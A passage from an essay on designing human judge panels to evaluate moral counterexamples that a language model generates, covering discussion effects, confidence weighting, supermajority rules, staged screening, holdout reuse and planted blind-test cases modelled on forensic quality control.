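The diverse panels used different models and also gave them different demographic identities, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity was responsible. Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary. People in a moral discussion also haven't been told to believe something false. The results are a warning about panels that think alike, but they don't show that a diverse human panel would move towards the better moral verdict.

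### How small groups reach agreement on moral questions

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked audiences at events in Buenos Aires and Vancouver to rate the acceptability of controversial acts from 0 to 10 and to say how confident they were. The analysis covered 3,288 people in the first study and 582 in the second. Groups of three then discussed each act for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they agreed on one. In Buenos Aires, everyone also gave a new private rating afterwards.

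Groups were more likely to agree when the person with the middle rating was confident and the person with the lowest was not. The middle person's view also had the most influence on the shared rating. Navajas and colleagues interpret this as mediation, in which someone with a moderate view brings the others together.

The average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%, so discussion didn't consistently make people more moderate. Navajas and colleagues give the example of a group that starts with ratings of 0, 9 and 10. The average is 6.3 but the median is 9, so a consensus near the median would hide one member's complete rejection of the act. If the act were Carl's, the organiser would miss the objection the panel was supposed to report.

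The experiment measured whether groups agreed, not whether they reached better verdicts. Groups agreed more often when the person who found the act least acceptable was unsure, which suggests that hesitant objectors are likely to give way. Discussion could therefore remove their objections even when those objections are sound.

Discussion may also bias a panel towards saving the most lives. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* describes earlier research suggesting that groups support harmful acts for the greater good more strongly than individuals do. A panel that decides about Carl through discussion may therefore be more willing to accept the noise than its members would be alone. The organiser couldn't tell from the group's decision alone whether discussion had corrected an emotional reaction or made the killing easier to accept.

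The safest arrangement is to collect private verdicts, let some judges discuss the case, and then collect private verdicts again. The organiser can use the discussion to find missing facts and new reasons while keeping the original vote. If the discussion reveals a missing fact, new judges should read a corrected story, just as they should when a defender calls a case underdescribed. Privacy matters because people may avoid expressing an unpopular moral view in front of others. Awad and colleagues found that people endorsed sacrifice less in countries where it is harder to form new relationships, and suggest that social pressure may be one reason.

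### Giving confident judges more weight

Some evidence supports confidence weighting on factual questions. In the same experiments by Carro and colleagues, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but only 27.6% of answers were that confident. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers it an open question whether weighting human judgments by confidence would improve the training of AI systems.

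The case for weighting verdicts by confidence is weaker for moral questions, because no answer key exists to check whether confident judges are right more often. In experiments by Navajas and colleagues, people with extreme ratings were usually more confident than people with moderate ones, so weighting by confidence would tend to give extreme views more influence.

Weighting votes by confidence can reverse a result. Suppose six of 11 judges reject the noise with an average confidence of 55, while five accept it with an average of 80. The unweighted vote is six to five for rejection. If each vote counts in proportion to confidence, rejection gets 6 × 55 = 330 points and acceptance gets 5 × 80 = 400. The result now depends on what produced the confidence, which could be good judgment, a strong temperament or a persuasive text.

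In experiments by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 when a single adviser argued for one answer, but accuracy did not improve. Because a persuasive text can raise confidence in this way, the organiser should give each judge's vote equal weight and report confidence separately. The confidence scores can help show which judges a defender persuaded and which cases need another look.

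### Requiring more than a simple majority

An organiser can also require a supermajority, such as eight of 11 judges, before counting a case against the principle. The table gives each rule's chance of recording a refutation, assuming judges decide independently once they have read the case. Each judge has a 30% chance of rejecting what the principle requires in a plain harmless case, 60% in a manipulative one and 70% in a sound refutation.

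| Votes needed | Plain harmless case | Manipulative case | Sound refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 8% | 75% | 92% |
| 8 of 11 | 0.4% | 30% | 57% |
| 11 of 11 | 0.0002% | 0.4% | 2% |

Requiring eight votes would greatly reduce false refutations, but the panel would miss 43% of the sound ones. Requiring a unanimous vote would make it miss nearly all of them. Unanimity is therefore a poor test of a principle, since one committed supporter could block every refutation.

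A larger panel makes a supermajority rule more accurate if the threshold is between the share of judges who vote for refutation in the manipulative case and the share who do so in the sound one. When those shares are 60% and 70%, a panel of 101 judges with a requirement of 68 votes lowers the chance of recording a refutation to about 8% for the manipulative case and raises it to about 76% for the sound one. If the manipulative case persuaded 75% of judges, a larger panel would again make the result worse.

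The organiser doesn't know these percentages in advance, and a search will keep looking for cases that pass whatever threshold the panel uses. A supermajority therefore works best alongside matched framings and orders. It should also apply in both directions. If a refutation requires eight votes, so should a finding that the principle survives the case, and any other result is a split.

### Telling disagreement from error

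A split panel may contain judges who are mistaken, judges who really disagree, or both, and the vote count doesn't show which. Suppose two 100-person panels judge the shark case under both endings, a week apart. In both panels, 60% reject the noise under each ending.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the noise under both endings | 55 | 35 |
| Accept it under both endings | 35 | 15 |
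| Reject it only under the ending about the killing | 5 | 25 |
| Reject it only under the ending about the rescue | 5 | 25 |

In Panel A, 10% of the judges changed their verdicts, no more than might do so after reading the same text twice. The judges on each side seem to hold stable views. In Panel B, half the judges changed their verdicts, so the 60% result is weak evidence of what they think of Carl. They might have changed because of the wording or because they had no settled view. A comparison group that reads the same ending twice would help separate these explanations.

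If a randomly assigned ending or order predicts the verdict, at least some of the judges are responding to something irrelevant. Real moral disagreement is more likely when a judge's culture or moral outlook predicts the verdict, especially if both sides understand the facts and stand by their reasons. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a whole group can share a prejudice and defend it consistently.

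The organiser should ask both sides for their reasons. Some judges might reject the noise because they think the fisherman could escape, and a clearer version of the story may change their minds. Others might accept every stated fact but believe that Carl may not kill one person to save five. No correction to the story would settle that disagreement, and outvoting those judges would not show they were wrong.

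Judges who deny that Carl ought to make the noise may disagree about whether he is permitted to make it. Suppose that 40% of the panel thinks he must make it, 35% thinks he may but needn't, and 25% thinks he must not. Then 60% reject what the principle requires, although only 25% think the act would be wrong. If the organiser reports only that 60% rejected the noise, readers are likely to misunderstand the objection.

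A split result can also depend on who was available for the panel. In the 42-country study, average support for the sacrifice in Footbridge was 51%, and countries differed considerably. A majority could support the sacrifice on a panel from one country and oppose it on a panel from another. If the organiser reports only the majority verdict, readers could mistake an effect of the choice of country for evidence about the principle.

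A split result is still informative. Judges who think carefully and deny that Carl ought to make the noise have a reason to reject the principle, and the other judges don't. The organiser should report how many judges are on each side and why, so that readers can decide which side they agree with.

For example, the organiser might report that 116 of 200 judges (58%) denied that Carl ought to make the noise, with a margin of error of about seven points. The organiser should also report the results for each framing and order, the share of judges who changed their verdicts, and any large differences between groups of judges. If most of the 116 and most of the other 84 keep their verdicts under every wording, the organiser should record a stable disagreement, even though the majority is statistically clear.

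## Running the whole procedure and measuring its errors

Some of the defences interfere with others. Judges who have heard a defender know which principle is under test, judges who have discussed a case no longer vote independently, and judges who have read one framing may carry their answer over to the next. Each of these steps affects only the steps after it, so an organiser can avoid most of the damage by putting them in the right order.

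Forensic laboratories have a rule for the order in which examiners see information, called linear sequential unmasking. As *Biased and Biasing* describes it, examiners study the evidence itself before learning about the suspect or a theory of the crime, then receive other information in order from the least biasing to the most. The FBI moved towards this approach partly because of circular reasoning in the case of a man named Mayfield, whom it had wrongly identified. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Judges on a panel should likewise read the story about Carl before seeing the principle, the advocates' arguments or the other judges' opinions.

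This order protects judges only from what they learn after reading the story, so the organiser still needs matched framings.

### The order of the steps

1. The refuter, the defender and the organiser agree in writing on the wording of the principle, the features they consider irrelevant, the number of framings and the vote needed for a refutation.
2. A language model writes cases in response to a neutral request. The informed group records what the principle requires in each.
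3. A first panel, blind to the principle, votes privately on one plainly worded text of each case, in random order.
4. New judges read the cases that passed, each judge seeing one randomly chosen framing of a case.
5. The defender tells the organiser which of the remaining cases leave out a fact or depend on an irrelevant feature, and the organiser repairs the texts.
6. A fresh panel votes privately on the repaired cases, again with one framing per judge, and with planted cases mixed in.
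7. The same judges see the framings of each case side by side and vote again. They then say what they think the study is testing.
8. Some of them read an exchange between the refuter and the defender and vote again. A few groups then discuss the case, and each member votes privately once more.
9. The organiser explains the purpose to everyone and publishes the results.

The defender appears twice because only some of the defender's answers have to reach the judges. If the defender thinks the fisherman might have escaped, the organiser can fix the text before the fresh panel reads it. If the defender raised that objection after the vote, the organiser would have to recruit another panel. The argument that Carl ought to make the noise has to wait for step 8 because it reveals the principle. The question about the study's purpose comes before that, at the end of step 7, while the judges can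 still only guess.

The blinded votes in step 6 decide whether a case passes. Later votes can only lower a case's standing. For example, a refutation becomes an unresolved case if the majority disappears after a fair exchange. If later votes could also raise a case's standing, a persuasive refuter could create a refutation that the blinded judges had not found.

Reordering doesn't resolve every conflict. Testing recruits on matched pairs of texts shows what misleads them, but it also teaches them to look for matched pairs. The organiser can instead test a random sample of the people available and recruit the panel from the rest. This means the organiser can't pick the least susceptible people, but results for a single person are too noisy to identify them anyway.

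### Screening in stages

Running every check on every case would be wasteful when most cases are harmless. As an invented example, suppose a model generates 1,000 cases, of which 10 are sound refutations. The first panel passes 90% of the sound cases and 5% of the others. Two further checks, the matched framings in step 4 and the fresh panel in step 6, each pass 90% of the remaining sound cases and 30% of the false refutations.

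| Stage | Sound cases left | Other cases left | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the first panel | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| After the matched framings | 8.1 | 14.9 | 35% |
| After the fresh panel | 7.3 | 4.5 | 62% |

The first panel filters out false cases most strictly, but most of the cases on its list of successes are still wrong because harmless cases outnumber sound ones by 99 to 1. The later checks improve the list but reject nearly two of its nine sound cases. A fourth check of the same quality would raise the share of sound cases on the list to 83% and reject a little under one more sound case.

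Staging also saves judging time. If 11 judges read each of the 1,000 cases and 80 judges read each surviving case at the two later checks, the panels give about 17,500 verdicts, compared with 80,000 if 80 judges read every case. Showing each judge only one framing is practical at the later checks because few cases reach them.

The 62% depends heavily on how many sound cases the model wrote. If only one of the 1,000 is sound, about 14% of the cases that pass the same three checks are sound. An organiser rarely knows how many sound cases the model wrote, so passing all three checks doesn't give a case a fixed probability of being sound.

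The table also assumes that a false refutation that has passed one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Suppose a fifth of the 49.5 false refutations contain a feature that misleads every panel, such as an irrelevant extra option that appears in all the framings, and so pass every check. The rest pass each later check 12.5% of the time. The matched framings still let through 30% of the false refutations, so the organiser sees nothing unusual. But about two thirds of those that remain contain the shared feature, and the fresh panel passes all of them. The final list has 7.3 sound cases and 10.5 false ones, so 41% are sound instead of 62%.

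In the worst case, the fresh panel repeats every error the previous check made. All 14.9 false cases pass, and the share of sound cases falls from 35% to 33%, because the extra check removes only sound cases.

Checks are therefore more useful when they can fail in different ways. Telling a panel what the previous one decided makes it more likely to repeat the previous panel's errors. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses the only empirical study of second opinions in firearms examination. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first's conclusion. The study used real casework without known answers, so it can't show which examiner was right, but a second opinion that mostly follows the first adds little information.

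### A fresh panel for the final decision

A generator that learns from a panel's verdicts adapts to the particular people on it. The same problem arises with holdout sets, which are data that an analyst sets aside to test a prediction rule developed on other data. The first test is fair, but if the analyst changes the rule in response to the result and tests it again on the same data, the rule starts to fit chance patterns in that data.

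In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how large the error can be. They created 10,000 examples for developing a rule and 10,000 for the holdout set. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by chance, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that seemed related to the label in both sets, kept the 500 strongest and combined them into a rule. When tested on the holdout set, the rule had a measured accuracy of over 63%, because each of the 500 numbers matched the holdout labels slightly by chance and the rule combined these small matches.

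A moral panel is a sample of people, just as a holdout set is a sample of data. Each case splits the judges into those who reject the act and those who don't, and the organiser wants to know how the wider population would split. A search that makes many small changes to a case and keeps each one that wins a few more votes does roughly what the simulated analyst did.

Something similar seems to have happened with real voters. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by people's votes on their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and withdraw scores they didn't like, and that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. It also concludes that choosing the best score biased the rankings, and that access to Arena data led companies to fit their models to the Arena rather than improve them in general.

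Selection can mislead even without learning. Suppose an organiser writes 27 versions of the shark case, half of all potential judges would reject the act in each, and a separate group of 40 judges reads each version. Chance alone will raise the highest of the 27 rejection rates to about 66% on average. If a new group of 40 reads that version, the expected rate is 50%.

Dwork and colleagues write that, before their paper, the only known safe approach was to collect a new holdout set each time an analysis depended on earlier test results. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, makes a holdout set reusable by revealing very little about it. Applied to panels, it would compare the shares of the search panel and the final panel that reject an act. If the two shares are close, the organiser receives only the search panel's figure. If they are far apart, the organiser receives the final panel's figure with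 random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It returns no more results once the budget runs out.

The guarantee requires too many judges to be practical for panels. With the constants in the proof, keeping 100 answers within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would take about 1.4 million judges. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the method tolerates only a limited number of bad hypotheses, which is a serious restriction when nearly all the hypotheses a search produces are bad.

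A simpler method from the same paper gives a more useful figure. The final panel answers only yes or no to each case, and stops after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose it says yes when at least 60% of its members reject the act, and stops after two yeses or 100 cases, with each case revised in light of its earlier answers. A yes is mistaken if no more than half the population would reject the act. With at most two yeses, there are few enough possible sequences of answers that the organiser can allow for all of them. By this reasoning, about 750 judges are enough to keep the chance of any mistaken yes below 5%, or about 380 if the organiser fixes all 100 cases in advance.

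A panel of people makes a worse holdout set than data does, because people get tired, remember earlier versions and notice what keeps changing. A fresh panel is therefore safer for the final decision, and its verdicts should not go back to the generator. If the organiser revises a case after that panel rejects it, the revised version needs new judges.

None of these methods protects against a phrase like "being killed", which can mislead a fresh panel and the wider population alike.

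### Building planted cases

To measure how often the procedure fails, the organiser needs cases whose right treatment is known. The Houston Forensic Science Center has used such cases to test its analysts, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. A separate quality division prepared evidence with known answers, such as blood with a known alcohol content, and submitted it as ordinary police work. By 2018 the target was for these tests to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework. From September 2015 to the end of 2018, analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests.

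The secrecy matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories received both declared and disguised tests. The laboratories made false matches and missed true ones more often on the disguised tests.

A moral panel needs two kinds of planted case. A planted misleading case starts from a situation in which the refuter and the defender agree that the principle gives the right answer. Suppose the shark threatens five swimmers on one side of the pier and a fisherman on the other, and Carl's boat can reach only one side in time. If both advocates agree that he ought to go to the five, the organiser can make the case misleading by ending the question with "leaving the fisherman to be killed". A panel that then counts the case against the principle has made an error that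 both advocates recognise.

A planted sound case is one that both sides agree refutes a principle. The defender might not accept any refutation of the principle under test, so the organiser can use a different principle that both sides reject, such as "one ought always to tell the truth". The case against that principle might involve a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Judges who haven't been told the principles can't tell that this case is aimed at a different one, and including it helps disguise the purpose of the other cases.

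The advocates should classify each planted case separately and in writing before the panel votes, and the organiser should drop any case they disagree on. Agreement between them doesn't prove the classification is right. Scurich and Albright distinguish scoring a test against the truth from scoring it against a consensus, and only the second is possible in ethics. Even laboratories with physical evidence sometimes record the wrong answer for a test sample. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a planted sample that should have contained only cocaine, and the quality division turned out to have contaminated it. So when a panel disagrees with the advocates' answer, the organiser should look at the judges' reasons before recording an error.

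Misleading features also need to be tested on people outside the panel. If the ending about the fisherman doesn't change any of their verdicts, passing that case doesn't show that the panel can resist being misled. Scurich and Albright make the same kind of complaint about commercial tests for firearms examiners, which are usually easy enough for any competent analyst to pass.

Planted cases must look like the rest. Houston's analysts recognised some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, and others because fingerprints appeared on parts of a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. The language model that writes the ordinary cases should therefore write the planted ones too, and the same editor should rewrite both. The laboratory also gave analysts a gift card for each test they spotted and fined them a dollar for each wrong guess. This helped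 it improve the disguises but made analysts hyperaware of the programme. A similar reward might lead moral judges to hunt for tricks instead of thinking about the case. It is better to tell them at the start that some cases are tests, and ask at the end which ones they suspected.

Asking reviewers to look for flaws is a poor substitute for measuring verdicts. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers who took part found about three of the nine errors on average. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none. An editor who reads the cases and sees nothing misleading may still have missed something.

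### What an error count can show

Suppose the fresh panel makes no errors on 60 planted misleading cases. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the procedure makes no errors in 60 trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 4.9%, because any higher rate would produce no errors less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who report no complications estimate the upper bound as 3/n when the number of trials, n, is more than 30. This gives 5% for 60 trials. One error in 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

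These bounds are high for a search that produces hundreds of false candidates. The organiser would need about 600 planted cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.5%. At an error rate of one in 20,000, 95% of batches of 1,000 harmless cases would produce no false refutation, but showing that the rate is below that level would take about 60,000 planted cases without an error.

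Each planted case counts as one trial, however many judges vote on it. If 80 judges read each of the 60 cases, the organiser has 60 trials, not 4,800. The effective number may be smaller if the cases resemble one another. If they consist of 12 misleading features in five stories each, and a panel that resists a feature once always resists it, there are only 12 independent trials and the upper bound is 22%.

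Pooling results from different kinds of test can hide the same problem. Houston's 901 satisfactory results give an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate, but they mix blood tests, drug analyses, fingerprints and mobile phones. The firearms section completed only 25 planted cases, not counting blind second opinions, so its bound is about 11%. A panel judging moral cases should likewise report its results on planted cases about wording separately from those about extra options.

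The planted sound cases measure how many real refutations the panel misses. If it recognises 54 out of 60, its estimated recognition rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 96%. Without this figure, a panel that dismissed every case would seem to perform perfectly.

The organiser must also decide beforehand how to score planted cases that the panel leaves unresolved. Scurich and Albright discuss a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared bullets from a known gun with four others, none of which matched. For three of them, about half the answers were "inconclusive", and the testing company accepted these as correct partly because they were so common. False matches made up 19% of all answers for those three bullets, but more than a third when inconclusive answers are excluded. For a moral panel, it seems best to report errors, correct decisions and unresolved cases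 separately.

The 2023 result also shows that a good record on familiar tests can reveal little about performance on unfamiliar ones. Error rates on the company's firearms tests had generally been 1% or less. In this one, three of the bullets came from a single gun that wasn't the known one, and some examiners assumed there had to be a match somewhere. Planted cases have the same weakness because they contain only the kinds of manipulation somebody has thought of, and a search can find others. If a panel makes no errors on 60 cases about wording and extra options, that puts no upper bound on its error rate for other kinds of manipulation.

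The organiser can narrow this gap by adding features that have misled judges to the planted cases for future panels. The organiser can do this when the fresh panel rejects a case that earlier judges accepted and the two advocates agree on which feature misled those judges.

### Keeping the mixture of cases steady

Planted cases also change how often judges see an act that seems wrong, which can shift their standards. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants. Those participants then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the start, while participants who saw a steady mixture did not change. This is direct evidence about ethical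 judgement, but of research proposals rather than philosophical cases.

In related experiments, Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots among purple ones. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling some purple dots blue. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this, and neither did telling them to be consistent, even with a cash reward. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

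Staged screening considerably changes the mix of cases that judges see. In the invented example, only about 6% of the cases pass the first panel, but every case that reaches the fresh panel has already persuaded most of the earlier judges to reject an act. If the blue-dot results carry over, the fresh panel may become more tolerant of such acts and miss sound refutations. The organiser can add harmless cases to the later stages and keep their share constant within each session. To check whether standards still drift, the organiser can also give a few identical cases to some judges early and to others late.

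The extra reading is manageable if judges share it. Suppose 23 candidates reach the fresh panel, along with 60 planted misleading cases and 60 planted sound ones, and each case needs 80 verdicts. If each judge reads 20 of the 143 cases, the panel needs 572 people.

### Warning signs

Some failures show up in the results before anyone knows their cause. The table lists signs an organiser can check for while the panel is running.

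| Sign | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer judges reject the act on the fresh panel than on the search panel | The search adapted to the first judges | Use only the fresh panel's figures |
| Many successful cases share a phrase or plot device | Cases inherited a misleading feature | Replace it in a random half of the cases and compare the verdicts |
| Most successful cases only just pass | The search is collecting evenly divided cases | Mark them as unresolved until more judges have read them |
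| Judges give reasons that depend on facts the text doesn't contain | The case is underdescribed | Repair the text and find new judges |
| Most judges guess which verdict the organiser wants | Blinding has failed | Discard the later verdicts and change the mixture of cases |
| The panel counts several planted misleading cases against the principle | The defences don't work against that feature | Stop, and re-examine every success that contains it |

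None of these signs proves that a case is manipulative. A good refutation can also pass narrowly, and several sound cases may share a plot because it exposes a single fault in the principle. The organiser should decide in advance how to respond to each sign. Otherwise, an organiser who hopes to refute the principle may investigate only the signs that favour it.

### Records for an outside reviewer

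An uninvolved reviewer should be able to recalculate every result and see what each judge knew when voting. In Houston, the quality division recorded the expected result, the reported result, the analyst and the relevant dates for each planted case. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, offers laboratories a worksheet for managing the information that reaches examiners. A panel could keep a similar sheet for each judge, listing the framing and order of the cases, any argument or discussion the judge encountered, and the time of each vote.

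The record should also contain the requests to the language model, every case it wrote, and the dated agreement from step 1. The failed cases matter as much as the successes because 12 refutations from 20 cases is a very different result from 12 out of 20,000. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises companies for withdrawing their lower scores, and publishing only the successful cases would be the same kind of selective reporting.

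The organiser should not publish the planted cases and their agreed answers until no panel will use them again, but can give them to the reviewer straight away. If the organiser publishes a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) of the file containing them before the vote, outsiders can later confirm that nobody altered the answers.

### Choosing defences when judges are few

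Several of the defences take almost no extra effort. An organiser with only 60 judges can still request cases in neutral wording, mention both outcomes or neither in the question, shuffle the order for each judge, hide the principle and collect votes privately. A couple of people can work out what the principle requires, and a defender can point out missing facts before anyone votes.

The most important use of judges is the fresh panel that makes the final decision. With 60 judges, it would make sense to use 20 for the search and save 40 for this panel, even though the search will then be less accurate. Many false candidates will get past the first 20 judges, but the other 40 can still reject them. If all 60 take part in the search, none will be left to give an independent verdict.

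The organiser should also reduce the number of cases before reducing the number of checks. Forty judges can give careful verdicts on five finalists, with about 20 judges randomly assigned to each of two opposing framings. Groups of that size can reveal only a very large effect of wording, because chance alone can produce a gap of about 31 percentage points. Distinguishing a majority from an even split also takes at least 27 of the 40 votes. A small panel can therefore confirm one-sided results but should leave close ones unresolved.

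When resources are limited, the organiser can first cut group discussion, additional framings and the full exchange between advocates. A large set of planted cases won't be feasible either, and even if the panel passed ten, the upper bound on its error rate would be 26%. Three or four planted cases are still worth including, because failing even one would reveal a problem with little effort from the organiser.
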